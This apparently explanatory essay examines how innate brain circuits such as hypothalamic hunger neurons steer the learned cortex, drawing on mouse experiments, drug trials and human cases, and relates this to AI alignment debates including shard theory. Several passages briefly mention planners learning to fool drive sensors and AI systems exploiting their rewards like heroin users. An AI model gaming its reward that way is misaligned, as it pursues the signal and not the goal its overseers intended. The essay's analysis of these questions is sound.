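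The anatomy offers some support. A 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues found that two small groups of neurons in the amygdala respond in very different circumstances and connect to different cells, as separate predictors should. Byrnes says he has no conclusive proof. Experiments that stimulate, damage or drug the goal system test more directly whether it directs the cortex.

### One thought about cake

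Byrnes gives the example of wanting another slice of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cake he had first eaten two years earlier. Before that first bite, he would have said he expected the cake to be good, but his predictors had no particular basis for scoring it highly. When the taste reached his medulla, innate circuits responded with saliva, hormones and a strongly positive valence, all well above the predicted levels. The predictors adjusted, and because the concept of eating this cake was active in his cortex at the time, that concept came to predict something good.

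Suppose his birthday is approaching and the cake crosses his mind. The concept of eating it is only weakly active, so the valence guess is only slightly positive. With no contrary evidence, the goal system copies the guess, and the thought lasts for a moment. Next he thinks of dropping a hint to his family. This would make eating the cake more likely, so the thought activates the concept more strongly and gets a higher valence guess. Deciding to drop the hint tonight raises the guess again. New thoughts replace those with low valence, while those with high valence persist, lead to further thoughts and can trigger muscle commands, so he eventually mentions cake at dinner.

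The cortex has to make these comparisons largely one after another, since holding two complete plans at once would need different activity in the same neurons. Rats seem to do something similar at a fork in a maze, where recordings from the hippocampus show activity representing one route and then the other. This makes the goal system's task much easier, because it never has to search through possible plans or compare two side by side. The planner supplies nearly all of what Ashby called variety, since a decision to keep or discard the current thought carries only about one bit. Byrnes's valence signal is graded and carries somewhat more.

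The goal system can also overrule the valence guess. Suppose Byrnes feels sick on the day he has to ring the bakery. One predictor predicts that the call will lead to eating, while the brainstem signals nausea. Innate circuits combine the two and make the thought of calling unpleasant, even though the cake will arrive a week later, when he will want it. He may still call if the valence guess is strong enough. He may also think of himself as someone who plans sensibly, which is a different thought and gets a different score.

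*Social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this example doesn't show planning with a world model at all. On this view, Byrnes learned from other people to associate thinking about food with ordering it. That is plausible for much everyday behaviour, since few people work out for themselves that bakeries take telephone orders. But the objection concerns where plans come from. A plan learned from others still has to compete with other thoughts, and something still has to make it more attractive to a person who likes cake than to one who feels sick.

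In another, more worrying example from Byrnes, a person thinks of having surgery to alter their own hypothalamus, the predictors give the thought a good score, and the innate circuits approve it. Byrnes says it would be a mistake to see this as the planner outwitting the goal system, because neither part is an agent and the two work together like gears in a machine. Even so, the operation could remove the old targets, and nothing in the mechanism protects them unless the thought of losing them happens to score badly.

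### Reward as a fall in bodily need

Byrnes's account leaves open how innate circuits calculate a reward. For bodily needs, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula. They describe the body's state by a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood glucose and temperature. Each has a set-point, written h*₁, h*₂ and so on. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from all its set-points together:

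D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 6 units short of energy has a drive of 6², or 36. A snack that supplies 2 units leaves it 4 units short, with a drive of 16, so the reward is 20. The table shows the reward from the same snack in other conditions.

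| Condition before the snack | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units short of energy | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 units short of energy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| At the set-point | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 6 units short of energy and 8 of water | about 73 | about 66 | about 7 |

Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, less rewarding to a severely thirsty one, and punishing to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin show that the formula produces the effects of hunger and thirst whenever n > m > 1. The formula gives the goal system a simple way to pass the change test, since a change in the body's state alters the reward for the same meal without any change in the planner.

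They also prove that a planner that maximises these rewards will keep the body near its set-points, as long as it discounts the future. A version in discrete steps shows why. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps, the total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The planner cannot change D₀, so when γ is below 1, it can raise its total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of future drives. With no discounting, the drives in between cancel, and only the first and last affect the total. An animal that nearly starved for a month and then ate its fill would earn the same total reward as one that ate every day. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount rewards.

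The result is good news about indifferent planners. A planner that cares about nothing except reward will still look after the body, provided that the reward tracks the body's real condition. But digestion is slow, and an animal has to learn from a meal before the nutrients arrive. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, propose that the brain calculates the reward from taste, using an estimate K̂ of what the food will do for the body. Experience corrects the estimate:

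new K̂ = K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

K is the actual effect on the body, and ε sets the speed of learning. If a taste predicts 5 units of sodium but the body gains none, an ε of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 4.5.

A reward that depends on taste can be wrong. Rats short of sodium drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, apparently because the two taste alike, although lithium does nothing for the shortage. They can tell potassium chloride apart and drink little of it. The simulated rats of Duriez and colleagues behave the same way, but this is only modest evidence for the theory, because the researchers had fitted the model to the real rats' avoidance of potassium. The same simulated rats then matched dopamine measurements, and this is stronger evidence. Many neuroscientists think dopamine, a chemical messenger, signals the difference between actual and expected reward. The dopamine response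 to sodium grew with deprivation and shrank as the need was met.

With learning, the formula allows an animal to act before something goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance, and simulated animals rewarded by the formula learned to do the same. Like Conant and Ashby's cow, they responded to a cause before its effect appeared. The goal system only had to measure temperature, without a model of ethanol, because the planner could learn what the cue meant.

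Some parts of motivation remain outside the formula. An animal that learned a food's value while hungry needs a way to lower that value when it is full, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) extends the theory to cover this. Other motives have no obvious set-point. Byrnes believes the desire for justice also comes ultimately from innate circuits, but nobody has written an equation for it. He says he doesn't know which circuits cause his occasional urge to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

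### Few neurons, many cell types

A goal system that has to deal with hunger, salt, temperature, pain and the need for company needs many separate mechanisms, and the cell atlases that Chen and Macosko review suggest that it has them. The atlases classify individual cells across the whole mouse brain by the genes they use. They contain thousands of cell types, with the greatest variety in the deep regions. Neuroscientists had expected the greatest variety to be in the cortex, which Richard Masland estimated in 2004 might contain as many as 1,000 types.

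Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a *power law*:

number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)ᵇ

The exponent b determines how quickly the number of types grows with the number of neurons. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if b were 1.2. These values are illustrative, but Chen and Macosko place b below 1 for the learned regions and above 1 for the evolved regions.

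The review compares regions of the adult mouse brain, so it doesn't directly show what happens as a brain grows larger over evolution. Gene activity may also not reveal innate differences in how cells of the same type connect, and critics of learning from scratch would expect such differences in the cortex. The review isn't an independent confirmation of Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. But the atlases are independent of him, and their findings would be hard to explain if the cortex held most of the brain's innate behaviours.

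A goal system with many separate drives may be harder to fool. A planner that learned to silence hunger would still have to deal with pain, nausea, loneliness and embarrassment. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI alignment may be difficult partly because engineers are trying to align powerful learners without such a varied set of objectives. The suggestion is reasonable but untested. Each extra drive also adds another sensor that a planner could learn to fool.

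This specialised machinery changes slowly. Experience can adjust the strength of a drive, but a new kind of cell has to evolve. For example, caribou use day length to time their migration, while the growth of the plants they eat depends on temperature. As the climate has warmed, the plants have started growing earlier, but the caribou still set out at the same day length.

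## What happens when the brain's goal system is switched, damaged or drugged

Experimenters can change a drive in minutes, whereas evolution needs many generations, so they can run the change test on a living brain. Much of the evidence comes from *AgRP neurons*, a small cluster in the hypothalamus that becomes active when the body is short of energy. They are named after agouti-related protein, which they release.

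### Turning hunger on

Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, used a virus to add a light-sensitive protein to the AgRP neurons of mice, so that blue light would make those neurons fire. Activating only 800 of them, in a brain of about 70 million neurons, made the mice eat voraciously within minutes. They ate rather than drank, and they needed no training or earlier exposure to the light. Mice in which the virus had reached more AgRP neurons ate more. According to *How to control eating behavior* (2011), an article from the oil chemists' society AOCS, the stimulated mice ate about 20 times as much in an hour as control mice. Stimulating a neighbouring group, the POMC neurons, made mice eat nearly 40 per cent less over a day and lose 7 per cent of their weight.

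This could be a feeding reflex, in which the light sets off chewing and swallowing without involving anything the mouse has learned. Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, tested whether the neurons could also drive a learned action. They gave the AgRP neurons an artificial receptor that let an otherwise inactive drug switch them on. Before using the drug, they spent five days teaching well-fed mice to poke their noses into a hole for a food pellet. Then they increased the number of pokes required, from one for the first pellet to four for the second, seven for the third, and so on. With their AgRP neurons switched on, the six fed mice kept working up to about the same number of pokes per pellet as they did after a 24-hour fast.

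In another test, Krashes and colleagues took the food away. The mice ran about for hours, dug, and kept returning to places where food had usually been. The extra running disappeared when food was available. Nothing suggests that AgRP neurons store the location of the food or the use of the hole. The mice had learned both, and changing the goal system was enough to make them use that knowledge.

Activating AgRP neurons seems to make mice hungry as well as making them eat. Siemian and colleagues (2021) trained mice to give one response when they had been fasting and another when they were full. Full mice gave the fasting response when the researchers activated their AgRP neurons. Activating a different group of hypothalamic neurons, which also makes mice eat, did not have this effect.

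Stimulated hunger can override other motives. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (Cassidy and Tong, 2017), a review, describes mice that took more risks, lost interest in other mice, and were less inclined to drink even when thirsty while their hunger neurons were switched on. This resembles the conflict test, but thirst and sociability are innate drives too, so it mostly shows one part of the goal system overriding another. The mice also avoided the side of a chamber where researchers had switched the neurons on, so they apparently disliked the signal itself. That gives an indifferent planner a reason to eat, but also a reason to find another way to turn the signal off.

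The hunger signal can drive eating after it has stopped. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers used light to stimulate AgRP neurons for an hour with no food in the chamber, then switched off the light and provided food. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after an overnight fast, and every mouse did so on its first trial. This helps to explain why animals eat even though their AgRP neurons normally quieten as soon as they detect food, before they have eaten any. Sternson's mice, in contrast, stopped eating when the light went out, perhaps because they had already been eating during the stimulation.

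When Krashes and colleagues used injections to activate the neurons twice a day for five days, the mice gained 4.6 grams, including 2.9 grams of fat, which is a lot for an animal that weighs 20 to 25 grams. After the injections stopped, the mice ate less than usual and lost all the extra weight within five days, so the overeating had not become a habit that continued without the signal.

These results support the idea that a small goal system can steer a larger planner, but a mouse walking to a food cup needs much less planning than a host arranging a dinner party. The experiments also did not vary the planner's size, so they cannot show whether 800 neurons would steer a larger one as effectively.

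### Removing the hunger neurons

If AgRP neurons steer eating, killing them should stop it. In *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice* (2005), Luquet, Perez and colleagues bred mice whose AgRP neurons carried the human receptor for diphtheria toxin, which makes cells far more vulnerable to the toxin. Seven days after one injection of the toxin, adult mice were eating less than 20 per cent of their normal amount. Mice given two injections reached that level in five days. They lost about a fifth of their weight, and the researchers had to put them down.

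The mice could still eat but had apparently lost the motive to do so. They drank more water than before, so they could still reach a spout and lick it, and they survived when fed by hand.

Newborn mice reacted differently. The toxin killed about 85 per cent of their AgRP neurons, yet they grew up only about 11 per cent lighter than normal. At nine weeks they ate as much as other mice, both ordinarily and after a 12-hour fast. The few surviving neurons might have taken over the work of the rest, so Luquet and colleagues gave some of these mice a second dose in adulthood, which should have killed those neurons too. Five of seven mice survived an injection into the brain, and five of eight survived one into muscle. Something other than the remaining AgRP neurons was therefore keeping most of them eating.

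What took over is uncertain. If it was another innate circuit, the goal system has backups. If it was the cortex or striatum, the planner had learned to eat without the usual signal. *Identification of AgRP cells in the murine hindbrain that drive feeding* makes the first possibility more plausible. It used mice that had been given, as newborns, a poison that removes about 99 per cent of hypothalamic AgRP neurons. Once the mice were grown, activating AgRP cells in the hindbrain still made them overeat and gain weight. A second group of cells can therefore drive eating, but the experiment doesn't show that these cells keep such mice alive.

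Either way, the exception shows that the change test can mislead. A part may steer behaviour in normal animals even if animals that lost it early enough for other parts to adjust behave normally. Removing a part at the start of development therefore doesn't test the same thing as switching it off in a mature brain.

The adult result is disputed. *Starvation after AgRP neuron ablation is independent of melanocortin signaling* (2008) also reported starvation within a week, and the finding reached textbooks. But Medical Xpress' *AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus may not be essential* (2023) reports that adult mice in two laboratories, one in Houston and one in China, kept eating normally after losing these neurons. The Houston group used a low dose of diphtheria toxin. A high dose reduced eating and weight, but it did the same to ordinary mice without the added receptor, and some died. The Chinese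 group instead activated a gene that makes cells destroy themselves. Its mice also kept their weight, though they ate less than normal after a fast.

Toxicity alone does not easily explain the 2005 result. Most of the control mice survived the same doses, and when Luquet and colleagues put the toxin directly into the brain, all the mice with the receptor stopped eating while the controls were unaffected. But the newer experiments killed the neurons by two methods, and neither caused starvation. *AgRP neuron hyperactivity drives hyperglycemia in a mouse model* describes a third method, which blocks the neurons' output without killing them. In nine mice that were obese because they lacked the hormone leptin, this reduced eating after a fast but did not change ordinary food intake over ten weeks. *The mitigation of activity-based anorexia by obese adipose tissue transplant* (2026) still treats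 the loss of these neurons in adulthood as fatal.

The safest reading is that AgRP neurons are sufficient to make a mouse eat, but that other signals can often keep it eating without them. Denis, Joly-Amado and colleagues (2015), in *Palatability Can Drive Feeding Independent of AgRP Neurons*, found that the neurons matter for eating plain food but are not needed when the food is delicious. Taste and hunger can thus each lead an animal to eat. This redundancy helps the animal survive, but it makes it hard to identify which part of the brain is controlling its eating.

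### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

Turning on hunger makes an animal want something it has wanted many times before. A harder version of the change test creates a need the animal has never had. Robinson and Berridge (2013) created such a need for salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*.

Researchers trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the chamber wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

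After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe sodium shortage, which none of the rats had experienced before. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt water, and the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

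To see why this is surprising, suppose the rat's brain stored only a number for how good or bad each lever had turned out to be, and that each experience moved the number a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The simulated rats of Duriez and colleagues corrected their estimates of a food in much the same way.

If the salt lever has a value of −2, seeing it once without salt water (a reward of 0) raises the value to −1.8, and seeing it ten times raises it to about −0.7. More repetitions would bring the value closer to zero, but never above it. The rats approached the lever before they had seen it even once without salt water. They had only ever experienced the salt as disgusting, so they had no good memory of it to replay.

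The brain must therefore have stored what the lever predicts, a salty taste, separately from how good that taste is, so the goal system could supply a new value when the need changed. Byrnes's bank of predictors would allow this, since innate circuits could combine a prediction of salt with a signal that the body lacks sodium. AlphaZero's trained network does not separate predicted outcomes from their value, so reversing the reward has no effect on it without retraining.

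Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for this kind of change:

value now = r + log κ + γV′

Here r is the learned value of the cue, V′ is the value of what comes next, and κ represents the body's current state. In the state where the animal learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the cue's value doesn't change. If r is −2, V′ is zero and κ rises to 20, the value becomes about +1. The formula describes the reversal, but κ has to apply only to salt, because otherwise the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. Most of the explanation therefore depends on how the brain knows which lever predicts salt.

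The switch may work instantly for a cue that the animal can see, but take longer to change a plan that depends on remembering the results of past actions. In earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss, rats that had learned an action to get salt did not always return to it when they became short of sodium. They first had to taste salt while short of sodium and find that it was good.

The prefrontal cortex does not seem necessary for the new preference. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, temporarily inactivated part of it in seven rats, and the rats still drank as much salt water as before when short of sodium. Inactivating the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, reduced their drinking, but a shortage still made them drink more. In six other rats, dopamine neurons became less active in response to salt under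 normal conditions and much more active when sodium was low. But blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not reduce the appetite. Verharen and colleagues conclude that the dopamine neurons detect the change in preference and that it originates somewhere else.

### Leptin and damage to the hypothalamus

Some rare conditions in people resemble these experiments. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and the hypothalamus uses leptin levels to gauge how much fat the body has stored. A few people are born unable to make leptin. Their brains get no signal of stored fat, however much they have, and they are intensely hungry from infancy.

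Sadaf Farooqi, Stephen O'Rahilly and colleagues reported in 1999 that a nine-year-old girl with this condition, who weighed 94 kilograms, lost about 16 kilograms during a year of leptin injections. In 2002 they described three treated children, including a three-year-old boy whose weight fell from 42 to 32 kilograms over four years, at an age when children normally gain weight. Very few patients have been studied because the condition is so rare, but the treatment replaces only one missing signal and the change in appetite is large. In 2007 the group scanned the brains of two patients as they looked at pictures of food. Seven days of leptin had changed how the striatum responded, as one would expect if a signal to the goal system changes how the learned part of the brain values food.

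Leptin acts on several kinds of cell, and AgRP neurons are among the important ones. *Identification of a GABAergic neural circuit governing leptin signaling deficiency-induced obesity* reports that deleting the leptin receptor from these neurons alone made adult mice eat 44.5 per cent more. The mice behaved as though their fat stores were low, even though the rest of the brain still had its leptin receptors.

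Evidence from damage to the hypothalamus is harder to interpret. Craniopharyngioma, a benign tumour that grows close to the hypothalamus, often injures it, as does surgery to remove the tumour. Around half of patients become obese, and many have a hunger that a full meal does not satisfy. They can remember the meal and understand that they have had enough, but this knowledge does not replace the missing signal of fullness. Their weight is a poor measure of their appetite, though, because the injury can also slow the body's use of energy and increase insulin, so some patients gain weight without eating unusually much.

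### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

Almost all of this evidence concerns food or salt, which the body needs and the hypothalamus can monitor. But Parkinson's drugs called *dopamine agonists* sometimes cause compulsive gambling or shopping, even though no innate circuit represents things like casinos. The disease kills dopamine neurons, and the drugs compensate by stimulating dopamine receptors directly.

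As NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains, researchers interviewed 3,090 patients, chosen at random from those attending clinics in the United States and Canada. The medical news service MDedge reported the results, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues presented at a conference:

| Current disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
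|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of these | 17% | 7% |

The difference is about one extra patient in ten. The study, which a drug manufacturer supported, was a single survey rather than a randomised trial. Doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to these disorders anyway. But the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose, so the drugs probably cause many of them.

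One common explanation is that dopamine normally dips after a loss, and a drug that keeps stimulating dopamine receptors hides the dip. Wins then still raise the value the brain assigns to gambling, while losses barely lower it. The gambler may understand the odds as well as ever and plan competently, but the plans are based on a value that the drug has distorted.

This is strong evidence that a human planner follows its value signal, but weaker evidence about where that signal comes from. Dopamine agonists act heavily on the striatum, which Byrnes places on the learned side of the brain. They may interfere with how the innate drives reach the planner while leaving the drives themselves unchanged. Most patients on the drugs develop none of the four disorders, so a changed signal does not produce the same behaviour in everyone.

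### Semaglutide and the return of appetite

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and another gut hormone, GIP. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, McMorrow, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave mice fast-acting relatives of these drugs and recorded the activity of their AgRP neurons. Imitating either hormone reduced the activity, and imitating both reduced it more. The more the activity fell, the less the mice ate. When the researchers used light to turn the neurons back on, the mice regained part of their appetite. The drugs therefore seem to work partly through the goal system, although the hunger caused by the light might have overpowered an effect of the drugs elsewhere.

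The human trials are much larger than the leptin studies. STEP 1 enrolled 1,961 adults who were obese or overweight, and both the semaglutide and placebo groups received advice on diet and exercise. Those on semaglutide lost an average of 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent on the placebo. The researchers followed 327 participants for a year after treatment ended, and those who had taken semaglutide regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

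They had eaten less for more than a year, long enough to form new habits, and they presumably still wanted to be thinner. When the drug stopped suppressing their appetite, their eating mostly went back up with it. Eating also followed appetite in Krashes's mice, though in the opposite direction. The advice on diet and exercise ended at the same time as the drug, so losing the drug may not explain all of the regain.

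Semaglutide may also reduce drinking. Christian Hendershot and colleagues reported in 2025 on a nine-week trial in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder. Those on low doses of the drug had weaker cravings than the placebo group and drank less on drinking days, but they did not have significantly fewer drinking days. Animal studies offer some support for a link between appetite and drugs of abuse. Cassidy and Tong describe experiments in which hungry mice respond more strongly to cocaine, and others in which leptin reduces drug-seeking. But semaglutide can also cause nausea, and it may act on the learned reward system as well as on hunger. Until researchers can separate these effects, they cannot tell from the trial which part of the brain the drug changed to weaken cravings.

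## When people act against their drives

The volunteers who stopped taking semaglutide regained most of the weight they had lost, but hunger does not always determine what people do when it conflicts with their other goals. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland, who were demanding the status of political prisoners, refused food until they died 46 to 73 days later.

The strength of that signal is hard to judge. People who stop eating altogether usually report that hunger pangs fade after the first few days, so for most of the fast a hunger striker may have less hunger to resist than an ordinary dieter does. But weakness, nausea and failing eyesight get worse, and the strikers kept fasting despite those too. Some of the others on the 1981 strike survived only because their families authorised treatment once they were unconscious.

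Hunger seems to stay at full strength during partial starvation. In 1944 and 1945, researchers at the University of Minnesota put 36 conscientious objectors on roughly half their usual food for 24 weeks. Most of the men kept to the diet, under supervision, and lost about a quarter of their weight. They thought about food constantly, and some started reading cookbooks.

Ordinary dieters have nobody supervising them. Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, recruited 80 people in the Netherlands who said they were dieting. Only six had lost weight in the past month or kept off an earlier loss. When offered foods they had rated as tasty but unhealthy, the dieters accepted about 63 per cent of the time.

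Celibacy can last much longer than a fast, because the body doesn't need sex to survive. Some monks and nuns keep their vows for fifty years or more, giving up sexual pleasure, a partner and children. But people with a weak sex drive may be more likely to take such a vow, and many who take it break it, so celibacy is poor evidence of how strong a drive people can resist.

Contraception makes Musk's example of sex without procreation possible, but it doesn't defeat any sexual signal. Despite some expense and side effects, a couple can use it for decades and have as much sex as they like. If people also have an innate urge to produce babies, separate from wanting sex and from caring for babies already born, contraception does frustrate that urge.

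### What evolution selected for and what the hypothalamus signals for

In Musk's example, the drive's target was met but evolution's was not. Other cases differ, because either target can be missed while the other is met.

| Case | What the drive signals for | What evolution favoured the drive for |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Sex: obtained | Offspring: prevented |
| Diet cola | Sweetness: obtained | Energy: missing |
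| An overweight person's diet | Food: partly refused | Health: often improved |
| Celibacy | Sex: refused | Offspring: prevented |
| Hunger strike | Food: refused | Survival: lost |

Only the cases in which someone refuses food or sex count against the idea that a small goal system can steer a large planner.

People who use human evolution as a warning about AI often cite contraception as a case of people acting against their drives. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the comparison in the title of a post, "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI", part of the *Shard Theory* series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022). One good reason to agree is that evolution changes genomes between generations and sends no signals during a person's life, so it has never rewarded or corrected anyone for choosing a contraceptive. Contraception shows what can happen when a process builds a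 goal system around stand-ins for its own target and then has no further contact with the planner. It provides little evidence about a goal system that signals to the planner all day.

Keeping the two targets apart also allows a better growth test than comparing people with chimpanzees. Over the past two centuries, science and schooling have greatly increased what human planners know, while the hypothalamus has had only about eight generations to evolve. People have used much of that knowledge to get more of what their drives signal for, such as sugar, warm houses and relief from pain. Chen and Macosko list obesity and addiction among the results of old drives in new environments. Over a shorter period, the world's average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two. The test is imperfect because the planners gained knowledge rather than a bigger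 cortex. Still, the drives seem to have kept most of their hold on people, while evolution's target has fared much worse.

### Looking for self-control in the brain

Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned the brains of 37 dieters to find what changes between wanting a food and turning it down. Each dieter rated 50 foods for taste and healthiness. The researchers then picked one food that the dieter had rated neutral on both, and asked the dieter to choose between it and each of the others. The choices were real because one of them, picked at random, took effect at the end.

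The researchers classed 19 of the dieters as self-controllers and 18 as not. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low behind the forehead, rose with how much the person wanted the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others. A second region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), was more active when dieters resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. Its activity did not follow the health ratings, so it did not seem to hold a rival set of values. Hare and his co-authors concluded that it adjusts the single value signal in the vmPFC through a third region.

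Scholz and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 80 dieters. Only six met the original criteria for self-controllers (not necessarily the six who had lost weight), so the researchers loosened the criteria and got 15. The value signal again reflected health among the self-controllers and not detectably among the others, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

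The result for the dlPFC did not hold up. The region was no more active in self-controllers when they resisted, and if anything less. The original analysis had picked out each person's most responsive point within the region. When Scholz and colleagues applied the same procedure to white matter, the brain's wiring, where they expected no such effect, it produced an apparent self-control effect there too. Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*, did find more activity in the region in young women with stronger self-control, so the question remains open. But Scholz and colleagues raise the possibility that successful dieters find the cake less tempting to begin with, in which case much of what looks like self-control involves little conflict. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of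 regulatory effects* reports evidence that when people do make a deliberate effort, its effects fade once they stop concentrating on it.

Both of these regions are in the cortex, so they belong to the planner. Evidence that the planner acts on the goal system itself comes mostly from mice. *Integration of cortical inputs in the lateral hypothalamus* (Razenberg, de Greef and colleagues, 2026) traced connections from the cortex to the lateral hypothalamus, which helps control feeding and arousal. The strongest connections came from the medial prefrontal cortex and preferentially reached cells that send signals back to it.

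This pathway can increase eating. *A prefrontal cortex-lateral hypothalamus circuit controls stress-driven increased food intake* (Supiot, Kooij and colleagues, 2026) reports that full mice ate more fat, but no more ordinary food, when the pathway was stimulated with light five times a second. Stimulating it one or ten times a second had no such effect. Mice usually eat extra fat after an aggressive mouse has bullied them for two days, but silencing the pathway prevented this without affecting normal eating. *Prefrontal cortex-to-hypothalamic outputs orchestrate cue-potentiated palatable food consumption via AMPKβ2 signaling* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that full mice overate in a chamber where they had learned to expect fatty food, and that this required prefrontal signals to the hypothalamus.

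Other experiments suggest the opposite. *A cortico-hypothalamic circuit regulates metabolism and stress resilience in a sex-specific manner* (Drakopoulos, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which activating much the same pathway made mice eat less. When Drakopoulos's team destroyed the pathway, males on ordinary food gained extra weight but females did not. The team found no difference in how much the mice ate, but measured this only about six months later, when the males' weights had already diverged. *The anterior insular cortex unilaterally controls feeding* reports that signals from a different area, the insular cortex, made hungry mice stop eating in the middle of a meal.

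The cortex can evidently turn feeding circuits up or down, but no mouse in these experiments was refusing food to serve another goal. In the stress and chamber experiments, the cortex relayed information about what the animal had experienced, and the animal then ate more. Byrnes's account predicts this kind of signaling between planner and goal system. A hunger striker's cortex might suppress appetite by the same route, but nobody has shown that it does.

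### Managing one's own drives

A planner can also influence the goal system by supplying its signal from outside. Urstadt and Berridge (2020), in *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, let rats switch on a laser that stimulated their hypothalamus. Stimulating one part of it at first made the rats eat a great deal, but they made only a mild effort to get the stimulation. After repeated exposure, the same rats ate less and stimulated themselves more.

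Addictive drugs give people a similar option. Heroin acts on the receptors for the brain's own opioids, so it produces a powerful signal of something good without the food or company that usually comes with it. An addict who goes hungry to buy heroin is still following a signal from the goal system's side, but isn't reaching the target behind it. An indifferent planner behaves this way, and some AI systems exploit their rewards in much the same way.

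Most people who hear how good heroin feels never try it, which would be strange if people simply sought as much reward as possible. In Byrnes's model, the idea of taking heroin doesn't produce a strong prediction of pleasure in someone who has never tried it, but it does bring up unpleasant associations with addiction and disgrace. Byrnes similarly had no strong prediction of pleasure from *prinsesstårta* before his first slice.

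People also use less drastic methods in ordinary life. One is comfort eating. *Palatable‐Food–Driven Top‐Down Circuit Inhibits PVNCRF Activity to Mitigate Stress Via Peri‐PVNCRFR1 Neurons* describes how tasty food, acting through the prefrontal cortex, quietens stress neurons in the hypothalamus. A dieter can avoid having to refuse cake at midnight by not buying it. A drinker can take disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol cause nausea for up to two weeks after a dose. They can take it at breakfast, when the craving is weak, so that the brainstem's nausea circuits counter the craving in the evening. People can also reduce their appetite in advance with semaglutide. Few people would bother with these methods if they could count on overriding the drive in the moment.

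### Another drive, or a value that has become independent?

In Byrnes's view, the goal system still steers a hunger striker. Pride, loyalty and sympathy rest on innate drives, and they make the thought of giving up feel worse than the thought of another day without food. The planner follows the stronger combination of signals. Chen and Macosko cite case studies that lend this view some support, in which stimulating a patient's midbrain or hypothalamus brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. The same deep brain regions that produce hunger therefore seem able to produce motives that could oppose it.

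Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, give learned values more independence. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoctoral fellow, summarises their theory with the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person develops a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. A friendship shard favours plans that are good for the friend. Although reward formed the shard, the person can now act on it without expecting any reward. The overview *Shard Theory* suggests that shards can interact like parties to a negotiation, which might explain why people so often fail to do what they think best. On this view, a hunger striker's political convictions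 could override hunger even if no innate drive still supported those convictions.

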